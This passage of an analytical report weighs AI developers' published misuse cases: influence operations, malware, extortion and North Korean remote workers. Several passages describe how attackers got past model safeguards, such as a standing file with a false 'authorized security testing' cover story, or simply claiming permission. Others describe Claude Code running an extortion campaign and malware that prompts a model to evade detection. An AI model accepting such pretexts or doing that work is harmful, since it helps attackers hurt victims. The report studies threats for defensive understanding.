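|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop News," Russia | October 2025 | Articles and video scripts | 172 followers on its main X account | 2 |
| "Nine—emdash Line," China | October 2025 | Social media posts in bulk | Little or no engagement with most posts | 2 |
| "Fish Food," Russia | February 2026 | Posts and comments for a pro-Russian network | Over 150,000 views for one post | Top of 3 |
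| "Trolling Stone," several countries | February 2026 | Articles and comments about an arrest in Argentina | Some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| "No Bell," Russia | February 2026 | Articles and posts about African politics | Articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Burke Institute, Russia | August 2026 | Promotional posts | Few views for typical posts | Low 3 |
| "Bogus Bylines," Iran | October 2026 | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | Almost 100 published articles | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
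| "Dark Clark," Russia | October 2026 | Internal reports | A politician's public reaction | 5 |

Even a large follower count can overstate an operation's audience. OpenAI gave a low Category 2 rating to an operation with an X account, Focus Lens News, that had 17,000 followers. The account had tweeted for three days in 2014 under another name and then posted nothing until 2024, so the operators had probably taken over someone else's old account, and its followers may never have chosen to read their posts.

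"Stop News," a Russian operation that returned after a ban, allows a rough comparison over time. In 2025 its operators added short videos with an AI-generated newsreader, using ChatGPT to write scripts and prompts for other companies' video models. Their most popular TikTok video got 63,300 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that people had shared the YouTube videos or that news outlets had cited them. OpenAI also lowered the operation's earlier rating from Category 3 to Category 2. The higher rating had relied on apparent partnerships with British websites, which VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, had found were probably fictional.

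"Fish Food" came closest to a controlled test of what determines a tweet's reach. One of its users generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. Since the same model wrote both tweets from the same prompt, the difference in reach probably came from the accounts. Six tweets are a small sample, but Bot Mutiny reports a similar pattern across the 30 influence operations that OpenAI has exposed. Those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those relying on fake social media accounts.

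The campaigns of June 2026 used AI partly to run their operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users, probably from China, who asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms and manage interactions there. They also had it sort usernames into worksheets and polish their work reports. In one apparently new tactic, they invented Americans and Chinese immigrants who encouraged an influencer to keep criticizing the United States. The tactic takes some imagination, but people could carry it out without a model. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign against American data centers had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

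Outside comment on the Burke Institute also suggests that it used a very old tactic, claiming a famous partner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* says that the institute's website lists UNICEF as a partner, but that UNICEF denied being one. It also describes the institute's reach as modest.

All these ratings are limited as evidence about AI because they apply to whole operations, including the parts done without it. We also can't compare the Burke Institute with a version of it that didn't use ChatGPT. A low rating means that an operation failed to spread, but without AI it might have spread even less or cost three times as much.

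### China's "cyber special operations"

In one case, an actor had to manage without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI banned an account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used it mainly to edit status reports on "cyber special operations," the user's name for covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The reports suggested that the campaigns involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, such as flooding critics' conversations with irrelevant posts or filing false complaints to get their accounts restricted.

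These people were using some of the tactics years before the user asked ChatGPT to edit their paperwork. In August 2023 they spread fake obituaries and photographs of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. The user also described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and OpenAI had already linked that site to a Chinese influence network in May 2024.

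In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister of Japan. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to edit a status report that clearly described the same campaign, which had gone ahead with memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links and a hashtag that meant "right-wing symbiont" in slightly unidiomatic Japanese. The results were poor. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on the art-sharing site Pixiv had 108. The user said that the platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

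So the refusal did not stop the campaign, though it may have lowered the campaign's quality, since the clumsy hashtag is the sort of error a model would have corrected. The case is stronger evidence that the operators could do without ChatGPT than that they could do without AI, because they may have used other models. The staff used Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers, and one Pixiv account labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated.

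### Operation "Dark Clark"

The influence operation with the highest rating, "Dark Clark," was the first that OpenAI had ever placed in Category 5. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, which suggests that AI is not what makes influence operations succeed.

The incident behind the rating took place in Peru. The operators said that in May 2026 they emailed schools, posing as Lima's education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine and Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera, but many Poles detest him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian news outlet reported such an event at one school. A Polish report on it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry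 ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

The operation also included a fake research center that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The center hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published seems to have been their own original research. A Russian operation had posed as an independent news outlet in a similar way in 2020. OpenAI thought that "Dark Clark" and the Iranian operation it reported at the same time "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age," with AI making some of the work easier.

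All this fits the view that attackers use AI to do familiar work faster. The Peruvian story spread because of a forged email, an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians, and a politician who was fooled. The forgers might have used a model to write the email, but they could have written it without one with little difficulty.

This case is limited evidence, though. The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and Antoniuk reported that at least some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. They may have made other material with models whose use OpenAI could not observe. The rating also depended on one politician's response. If that politician had ignored the story, the operation would presumably have been rated Category 4, even with the same methods and the same use of AI.

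### Whether enough speed amounts to a new capability

The main objection to this reading is that doing familiar work fast enough, or on a large enough scale, gives people a capability they did not have. Someone can raise this objection while accepting most of these facts.

Whether AI gives attackers a productivity gain or a novel capability depends partly on how one describes the task and whether one is talking about a person or an organization. Suppose a model lets a scammer keep up 200 conversations at a time instead of 20. The scammer could already write messages to victims, but deceiving 200 people at once used to take ten scammers. The model saves a gang of ten money on wages, and it lets someone working alone do what only a gang could do before. OpenAI's own framework can account for these differences because its test considers scale, actor and cost.

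In June 2025, for example, OpenAI described people who used automated loops to produce tailored résumés in bulk for deceptive applications to remote jobs. Anybody can write one false résumé, but a small team without software could not write a different one for each of a thousand advertisements, and a simple template would not fit the job descriptions nearly as well.

Translation is perhaps harder to reconcile with the view that attackers use AI to do familiar work faster, because writing French is not familiar work for someone who doesn't know the language. One of the French captions in a "Stop News" video contained a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI inferred that somebody had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with French skills had checked it. The operators seem to have been making propaganda in a language they could not proofread. Such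 operations have long hired translators, and machine translation existed before ChatGPT, but these operators evidently didn't need to hire anyone.

"Bogus Bylines" is a stronger example. Its Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated the articles, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had been more than a shortcut for the Iranians because it helped them write prose that real outlets would publish. He thought a similar operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier. He was less impressed by the Russians behind "Dark Clark," whom he compared to anyone using AI to do less work. If he is right, "Dark Clark" fits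 the reading that attackers use AI to do familiar work faster, while "Bogus Bylines," described in the same OpenAI post, fits it only partly.

Something much harder can still be possible, and there are good replies to the objection. One is that the parts of an operation that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. If writing takes a third of an operation's hours, a model that wrote everything instantly would make the operation only one and a half times as productive, because the other two thirds of the work would remain. Somebody must still buy advertisements, acquire accounts that people follow, persuade editors or move the stolen money. The "Fish Food" tweets and the "Date Bait" advertisements both suggest that distribution mattered more than the supply of text. The "Nine—emdash Line" operators had plenty of posts but almost no readers.

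This reply gets weaker as AI takes over more of the work. If a model could do nine tenths of it instantly, the same arithmetic would give a tenfold gain. Propaganda is limited by how much attention people give it, but hacking doesn't need an audience, and agents can carry out many of its steps. So the objection matters most for hacking, including by the low-skilled extortionists Anthropic has reported. OpenAI did not treat the matter as settled even for its older cases. *Evolution, not revolution*, a news story about the October 2025 report, includes a comment that the old description still held, but that in AI "evolution moves fast."

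### Google's change of view

In November 2025, Google began to move away from the view that attackers use AI only to do familiar work faster. Its analysts reported that threat actors had begun to deploy malware that queried a model while it ran. One experimental program prompted Gemini to rewrite its code so that security software would be less likely to recognize it. Google thought the program was still in testing and saw no sign that it could yet compromise a victim's device or network. The malware from Russia's APT28 was more serious, because the group used it in real operations against Ukraine.

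Google was right that this was a new technique, but it only partly contradicts OpenAI. APT28's malware asked a model for commands to gather information and copy documents from an infected computer. The group had been stealing documents for many years, and its programmers could certainly have written such commands themselves. The technique therefore gave these expert attackers a new way to do something they could already do. A program that keeps rewriting itself could eventually give its makers a new ability, if it let them get past defenses that had previously stopped them.

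Google made more modest claims in its next report, in February 2026. It again found threat actors working faster with AI, especially when researching targets, writing phishing messages and developing malware, and it noted their early interest in AI agents. But it had not seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. Google did not have a case of AI doing something most hackers cannot do until May, with the zero-day attack that a model had probably helped to develop. By November it was reporting an attack that it called fully automated.

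OpenAI's broadest statement about hackers dates from October 2025, four months before it released the first model it treated as High in hacking capability. Its reports since then have dealt mainly with scams and influence operations. In October 2026 it could still reasonably compare two propaganda campaigns with those from before AI, but its safety framework no longer covers propaganda. The best evidence about hackers using 2026 models comes from Google and Anthropic, and much of it is harder to describe as familiar work done faster.

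## The case that AI lets unskilled attackers do skilled work

In September 2026 Anthropic drew a bolder conclusion from its hacking cases: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." A political activist, several loosely connected criminals and a Russian espionage operator had each attacked many victims at once, and the company thought such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* took this to mean that state hackers had lost their advantage in skill over lone criminals. If so, some hackers already resemble the people in the novice tier, carrying out attacks beyond what their own training would have allowed.

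To show with a single case that AI let an unskilled attacker do skilled work, a developer needs evidence that the attack was difficult and that the attacker could not have carried it out without AI. Chat logs are good evidence of the attack's difficulty. The attacker's reliance on AI is harder to establish, partly because, as Anthropic itself warns, a sophisticated operation no longer reveals much about the person behind it. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* describes the same difficulty in connection with 832 accounts that the company had banned. If investigators can't infer either expertise or inexperience from an impressive attack, they have to look at other evidence, such as the questions the attacker asked. Labels like "hacktivist" and "lone operator" don't help much, because they describe the attacker's motive or the number of people involved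 rather than skill.

### Two malware makers

The earliest candidate is a person with little formal coding skill, described in Anthropic's first misuse report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). This person had a set of tools for doxing, or exposing people's private information. The first versions were basic, and Anthropic thought they were probably ready-made. With Claude's help, the person added facial recognition and a dark web scanner, and turned a simple script for generating malware into a program with a graphical interface, meant to produce malware that security software would miss.

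This is better evidence than most because the same person made or assembled both the earlier and later tools, and the later ones were much more advanced. But a long list of features doesn't prove that a program works, and Anthropic had not confirmed that anyone ever used the malware. The maker may also have become more skilled along the way.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes someone in the United Kingdom who had been selling ransomware since at least January 2025. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment for restoring them. The program cost $400, a fuller kit with a control panel cost $800, and a tool for disguising programs from security software cost $1,200. Claude helped write the encryption and the parts that avoid detection. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built or fixed these parts without Claude.

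The seller advertised on several criminal forums, but Anthropic reported no sales figures or victims. It also published none of the seller's questions, so outsiders can't check the rating. Reliance on Claude is by itself weak evidence of low skill, because the same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. That developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating it, which may mean the developer was already using it on people.

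Criminals were renting out ransomware long before they had AI. The seller's customers may have been the real novices, since they only had to pay, but any who could have bought a kit elsewhere gained little from a model having written this one, except perhaps a lower price.

### North Korea's remote workers

In the August 2025 report, the best evidence that users lacked skill comes from a North Korean employment scheme, not from hacking. Google had seen applicants in the same scheme drafting cover letters, and the wages of those hired went to the regime. Anthropic observed some of them after they were hired and concluded that they could not write code, fix errors or even correspond professionally without Claude. They still passed technical interviews and did work that satisfied their employers, which according to public reporting included Fortune 500 companies.

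About 61% of their activity on Claude was front-end development, work on the visible parts of websites and apps. Another 26% was general programming, 10% interview preparation, and 3% work on servers and databases. Roughly 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. Anthropic published simulated examples of their questions, including how to use Outlook, how to check whether a common programming language is installed, and what the symbol "^_^" means.

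A trained software engineer would be very unlikely to ask the second of these. The others are weaker evidence, because a good programmer from an isolated country might not know Western office software or emoticons. One example is about setting up a complicated system for moving data between many servers, which many competent engineers would also look up. The rating still seems right overall, and unlike the ransomware seller's, it comes with examples that readers can examine.

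Anthropic could also compare these workers with earlier ones who had done similar jobs without AI, after years of training at North Korea's best universities. It thought that this training had limited how many workers the regime could send abroad, and that Claude and other models had removed the limit. AI therefore seems to benefit both the workers, who can hold jobs that were previously out of reach, and the regime, which gets more workers from the same number of university places.

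Of these cases, this one comes closest to the idea behind the novice tier. For months, a model compensated for professional training that the workers apparently never had. But their jobs were ordinary ones, and nearly everything they handed in was text or code, which a model can produce. Growing a virus also requires physical work.

### The extortion of 17 organizations

The best-known case in the August 2025 report is usually described as the work of one criminal with a very capable AI assistant. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from organizations and threatened to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

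Claude did much of the work. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal move through networks, selected data to steal, and made new versions of a tool when security software detected the old ones. It then analyzed the victims' financial records to calculate how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that mentioned each victim's budget and the regulations the victim might have broken. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

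However, the criminal had given Claude a standing file of instructions. It contained a cover story about authorized security testing, a list of preferred methods and guidance on which targets to prioritize. Anthropic's simulated version of the file includes a seven-step checklist for handling a new network. Beginners don't usually have preferred methods, though a beginner could copy such a file from a forum or ask a model to write it.

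Anthropic described a sophisticated operation in which one operator could have the effect of a whole criminal team, and it did not call this person a novice. It also said that AI could supply "instant expertise," so that an attack's complexity no longer matched the attacker's sophistication. Claude's part in the tactical and strategic decisions gives some support to that second claim. But the instructions suggest that the operator knew how such attacks work and lacked the colleagues to carry out 17 of them in a month.

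### The hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates

The main example of an amateur in the September 2026 report is a lone French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic labeled GTG-50029. In the spring of 2026, this person attacked European political parties, media organizations, think tanks and some of their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14.

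The hacktivist took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and applications from students, some of them minors. About 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform included people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined this material with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, then built a search engine and published it on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

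Claude helped develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, and the attack worked against at least four sites. AI agents also did reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked findings from different models.

Anthropic presented the case as an example of AI turning "low-level 'hacktivists' into advanced persistent threats," a term for capable groups, often state-backed, that stay inside networks for a long time. Its account contains little evidence that this hacktivist had been low-level. Anthropic describes no elementary questions like those of the North Korean workers and no clumsy early tools like those of the malware maker. The hacktivist built a scanner in Rust, a fairly demanding programming language, to find AI access keys that others had left exposed. They also built a way to rotate the stolen keys so that their traffic blended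 in with the owners'. After breaking into one site, they tampered with its backups so that restoring it would probably let them back in.

The published facts fit an experienced programmer with strong political views at least as well as they fit a beginner. Claude could have written all of this, and even suggested the backups, for someone who had never programmed. But a person who knows to check one model's findings against another's has probably been misled by such findings before. Anthropic did establish that one person built and ran all of it, which would have been remarkable even for a professional.

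The report's criminals are easier to classify because they had established businesses. Anthropic suspected that they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, and called several of them advanced threat actors. One had broken into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have also collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them for reporting security flaws. If the claim is true, the companies' own staff had judged the findings worth paying for. The French speaker with the ten rented servers had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for passwords and keys, and also ran a shop for stolen payment cards.

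AI made the affiliates fast. One went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, then collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

This case does support a claim about skill, though not one about novices. Anthropic noticed that the affiliates often did not understand the systems they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal, such as finding the valuable data, and left it to work out how the company's systems were organized. Even good hackers used to need time to learn an unfamiliar network. A model that can already work with hundreds of obscure products saves them that time.

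Other people in the report are also unconvincing examples of novices. The undergraduates in Hunan who appear in CyberScoop's account, for instance, were studying computing, and one was applying for jobs in the field.

### Google's six-hour campaign

The main case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's report of September 8, 2026, seems at first to support Anthropic. In less than six hours, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot, one prompt and a set of instructions for agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials. Following the instructions, the agents managed the scans, fixed errors and changed internet addresses to avoid being blocked, without waiting for a person.

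SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the attacker broke into an organization's cloud systems before putting the agents together and running them from there. So the attacker could already break into a company, or had bought access from someone who could.

Press accounts differ on who ran the six-hour campaign. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) names TeamPCP, a criminal group that had been planting malware since March 2026 in public code libraries that software developers rely on. TeamPCP writes its own malware, so it is not a novice. But The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) treats TeamPCP and the campaign as separate, and SiliconANGLE does not name the attacker. If SecurityWeek is mistaken, the attacker's skill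 is unknown.

Google's researchers thought the campaign mattered because the agents had combined existing techniques so quickly and independently, according to CyberInsider. They made no strong claim about skill. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told The Hacker News that agents would create "a scaled, faster adversary." The "lesser-resourced" attackers in SecurityWeek's headline are small groups that can now work at the scale of much larger ones, and small groups can be highly skilled.

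Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* also makes the claim about skill, describing lower-skilled actors in early 2025 who used AI "to bridge technical gaps." The six-hour campaign suggests how this could become more common. Once someone has written a good playbook for agents, other people can run it without understanding it. Anthropic found several groups, including the hacktivist, using free attack frameworks from the internet. Unskilled people have always been able to run programs that experts wrote, but the old programs stopped when something unexpected happened, while an agent can often find another way.

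### Being a novice at one thing

The most useful check on all these ratings comes from outside the AI companies. Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, collected logs that AI coding tools had left on computers used by malicious actors. Its analysts could therefore read what some attackers had typed, whichever company's model they had used. They also rated people separately for writing software and for running operations, which the developers rarely do.

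One person wanted a system for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Their questions showed that they knew little about programming, but they already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. A model built the basic system, but the devices failed to connect properly and the program was too large for the server, so the person had to keep asking for repairs. By then the model had begun treating the project as suspicious and was refusing to help, while the person insisted that the televisions were their own virtual machines. They ended up with a partly working system that they could not fix.

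A second person ran a bulk-email operation with tens of millions of addresses. Talos rated them between intermediate and advanced at handling mass email but between novice and intermediate as a developer. They understood how providers limit senders and could tell which results looked wrong, yet their instructions for the software were often as short as "u do it." The AI built a large platform, but the digital signature used to prove an email's origin did not work at any point in the logs. Day after day, none of the messages passed Google's check, and Gmail eventually slowed the mail down. Much of the work was the AI repairing problems it had caused earlier.

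The third, probably a French speaker, harvested passwords and keys from vulnerable web servers. Talos rated this person between novice and intermediate at programming, but intermediate at running an intrusion. Their tools contained mislabeled vulnerabilities, duplicated code and features that did not work as intended. Even so, one folder alone held more than 3,000 source files taken from victims.

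All three could fairly be called novice programmers, but at least two of them were not new to crime. The ransomware seller probably wasn't either, having known enough about the trade to set three prices and advertise in the right places. Anthropic rated the seller's programming but said less about the seller's other abilities.

Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Unskilled people got programs that technically worked but could do little, and they could hardly improve them, while skilled people built things that surprised the analysts. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that AI had "leveled the playing field" between criminals and states. Both could be right about the cases they saw. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which would tend to leave out beginners who got stuck. Talos could only study people careless enough to leave their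 logs exposed, so it may have seen more beginners.

The logs are also relevant to the assumption in OpenAI's framework that a novice could get as much out of a model as the company's best testers. Talos found that getting past safeguards took hardly any skill, since most people just claimed to have permission. Getting good work out of the model took more skill. The owner of the televisions, for example, had the same kind of tool as the experts but could not describe what was wrong.

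### Less skill, fewer people or less money

In its section on unsophisticated attackers, Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. Later in the report, it wrote that AI lowers both the skill and the labor a campaign needs, and it treated both as costs to the attacker. This makes economic sense because skilled people are expensive, but it combines three claims that need different evidence.

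Suppose a certain kind of attack used to take ten trained hackers a month. If one of them can now do it alone, the attack needs fewer people. If ten untrained people can do it, it needs less skill. If the original ten can do it with free software and someone else's computers, it needs less money. The first change would let existing criminals do more, but only the second would allow attacks by people who previously lacked the skill.

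A dating-app operation in the September report used AI to replace labor more than skill. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps on which about three quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Almost anyone can flirt by text message, but writing that many messages would have taken people an enormous number of hours. The studio still hired people for the video calls.

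Money is harder to assess because attackers got much of their AI for free. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys, and one of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks. The six-hour campaign ran on its victim's cloud systems. Other attackers pay for stolen access, and The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that its price more than doubled in 2026. The hacktivist's free supply depended on the custom scanner, so saving money took some skill in that case.

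| Case | Less skill? | Fewer people? | Less money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware maker, March 2025 | Yes, judging by the earlier tools | Unclear | Unstated |
| Ransomware seller, August 2025 | Probably, in programming | Perhaps | Unstated |
| North Korean remote workers, August 2025 | Yes, in ordinary programming | Perhaps, with several jobs per worker | Probably, through less training |
| Extortion of 17 organizations, August 2025 | Doubtful | Yes | Unstated |
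| French-speaking hacktivist, September 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Yes, with stolen AI access |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, September 2026 | Only in learning victims' systems | Yes | Yes, with stolen AI access |
| Six-hour campaign, September 2026 | Unknown, and doubtful if it was TeamPCP | Probably | Yes, with the victim's computers |

The 2026 cases are better evidence that AI saves attackers labor than that it gives them skills they lack, although Anthropic's heading suggests the reverse. Anthropic's 2025 reports contain better evidence about skill.

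The novice tier is about an attacker's skill, not team size or money. Evidence that attackers needed fewer people is more directly relevant to OpenAI's High level for hacking, which is about scale. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold sorts attackers by resources, so evidence that they needed less money is more directly relevant there.

### How serious the harm was

None of these cases came near the harm that the novice tier is supposed to prevent. Anthropic says its biological classifier is meant to stop novices from developing known weapons with potentially catastrophic impact, and OpenAI counts financial harm as severe when it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. If all 17 victims of the 2025 extortion campaign had paid $500,000, the criminal would have made $8.5 million. The FBI estimates that the entire North Korean scheme, including the workers who don't need Claude, earns hundreds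 of millions of dollars a year, about a thousandth of OpenAI's figure.

The damage goes beyond ransoms and wages. An airline whose systems hold tens of millions of passenger records has a lot to repair after a break-in, and people whose political opinions end up in a searchable database may be in danger for years. The extortion campaign also reached healthcare providers and emergency services, where shutting down the systems could have killed people. The criminal chose to steal data and leave the systems running. Someone with the same access and a different aim might have caused much worse harm, though probably still not on the scale OpenAI has in mind.

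Greater autonomy did not reliably mean greater harm either. Anthropic noted that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in its 2026 report. The people who seem most likely to be novice hackers, the malware maker and the ransomware seller, have no confirmed victims, while the large thefts involved people who showed at least some signs of skill. This fits what Talos found about skill. Timing could also explain it, because both apparent novices were using models from early 2025, which were much weaker than the ones the hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates had a year later.

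## The case that the reports cannot test the postulated actors

Nobody in the published cases came close to killing thousands of people. This may not be good evidence either that the attackers in the safety frameworks don't exist or that they just haven't appeared yet. The novice and expert tiers may be planning assumptions about rare, severe events, which published cases can neither confirm nor refute. If an engineer designs a dam to withstand a flood that comes once in a thousand years, twenty years without such a flood is almost no evidence against the design.

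This reading doesn't seem to have a prominent advocate, but several authors hold parts of it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) contrasts criminal misuse, which is already doing substantial harm, with catastrophic risks, for which the evidence comes mainly from model tests and expert judgment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tried to derive numerical thresholds for hacking and biological weapons from expected harm, but found the biological evidence too thin to support a number. Anthropic wrote that its biological cases were not evidence of an imminent threat, but thought they showed that state-linked researchers were evading its controls to use Claude for dual-use work.

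The argument for this reading depends on how cases get into misuse reports. The attacker has to use a model that the developer can monitor, investigators have to notice the activity, and the company has to find the case interesting enough to publish.

### Choosing the cases

Commercial security firms' reports had this problem before AI developers' reports did. *A tale of two cybers*, a study of the firms' reports, argues that the firms look at only some threats and publish reports on only some of those. They favor advanced attacks on prominent victims. Attacks on civil society groups, which can't pay for expensive protection, tend to go unreported.

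Social media companies' reports on propaganda also reflect what each company counts. François and douek (2021) compared the disclosures of Facebook, Twitter and Google in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*. Twitter archived only campaigns it could reliably attribute to a state. Facebook disclosed a handful of campaigns run from within the United States, but none appeared in the other two companies' reports, even when they had spread across several platforms. Google's and Twitter's reports included Spamouflage, a large Chinese operation, but Facebook's did not. François and douek concluded that such reports record the campaigns a platform chose to investigate and disclose under a particular policy.

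Anthropic's selection of cases matters most in biology. The company wrote that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, that more capable people make their requests look harmless, and that it was reporting harmless-looking interactions. If it had also banned ten amateurs in the same months for openly asking how to make a weapon, they might not have appeared in the report. The absence of amateurs from its biological cases is therefore very weak evidence that there weren't any.

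Totals don't solve the problem. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring against harm from AI agents, notes that companies find more violations when they invest more in detection. If bans double in a year, the cause may be more criminals or more investigators. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogs failures of AI agents and attacks on them, warns that its counts depend on who publishes reports and can't be used to estimate how common incidents are. It also counts a coordinated campaign as one record, however many victims there were.

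### Catching the careless

Investigators are more likely to catch people who make mistakes or say what they are doing. The studio behind the fake dating apps did neither. Its instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and Anthropic noted that no single conversation showed either the deception or the charges.

Some people may have nothing to hide because they don't know what their work is for. The Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If they had asked a chatbot for help, their questions would have been sincere, and an investigator would have found no sign of bad intent in them.

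Some services offer zero data retention, which means they don't keep users' conversations, so sometimes there is nothing to read. Anthropic found a platform that used such a service to give virologists access to Claude in countries where it doesn't offer the model. The operator returned within days of being banned.

Developers are therefore probably less likely to catch people as their skill and resources increase. A beginner who bluntly asks for forbidden help is likely to set off a classifier, while a well-funded team with a plausible grant application and someone in charge of secrecy may not.

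### Open models and other providers

A developer may no longer be able to observe an attacker who switches to another model. One subscriber, whom Anthropic believed to be a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that the finished system ran on local models, so banning the account did not affect it.

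The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, called OpenAI's reports a "brief window" because he thought attackers would be running their own models by the following year. Not all of them are. Many people in Anthropic's 2026 report stole access keys or went through resellers to use Claude, which suggests that the best hosted models are still worth some effort to get. But Anthropic would mostly see those who still use Claude. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that knowledge of attackers' AI use already depends on only a few sources, a problem that may get worse as models improve.

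Many providers publish nothing comparable. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks involving their products. The group campaigns for American leadership in AI, which could bias its comparison, but the difference is large.

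Anthropic accidentally saw what some of the missing reports might contain. It found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Kimi when they loaded surveillance camera data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. If Moonshot had answered with its own model, outsiders would probably never have heard of the request.

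### Reasons to publish

Anthropic says it publishes its reports because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse. The research firm Forrester says of such publishing, "It is marketing," in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*. Forrester argues that many businesses hesitate to buy AI they don't trust, and that a report shows them a company catching an attacker and improving its safeguards. It also shows policymakers that the company can regulate itself. Forrester still thinks security teams should read the reports, since only the AI providers can see this activity.

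Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, found that Anthropic used its September report partly to defend its products. Anthropic pointed out that its Fable and Mythos models were almost absent from the cases, which subtly promoted its newer and more heavily guarded products. It also accused Chinese competitors at length of copying Claude, and said that an Alibaba operation had made more than 151 million exchanges with the model in three months. The accusations may well be correct, but Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in making them.

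Critics have also suspected political motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's response to Anthropic's disputed November 2025 report on an espionage campaign. He accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. LeCun was not a neutral observer either, since he had spent years leading AI research at Meta, which released open models of its own.

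Companies can also have reasons to disclose less. When Facebook and Twitter banned accounts linked to Turning Point USA, a conservative group, critics asked why the companies had not acted sooner. Google did not disclose whether it had looked for related activity, and François and douek note that it escaped criticism. Governments can also affect what companies report, because they supply some of the leads. France gave Facebook evidence about Russian disinformation in Africa while people associated with the French military were running their own deceptive campaign there.

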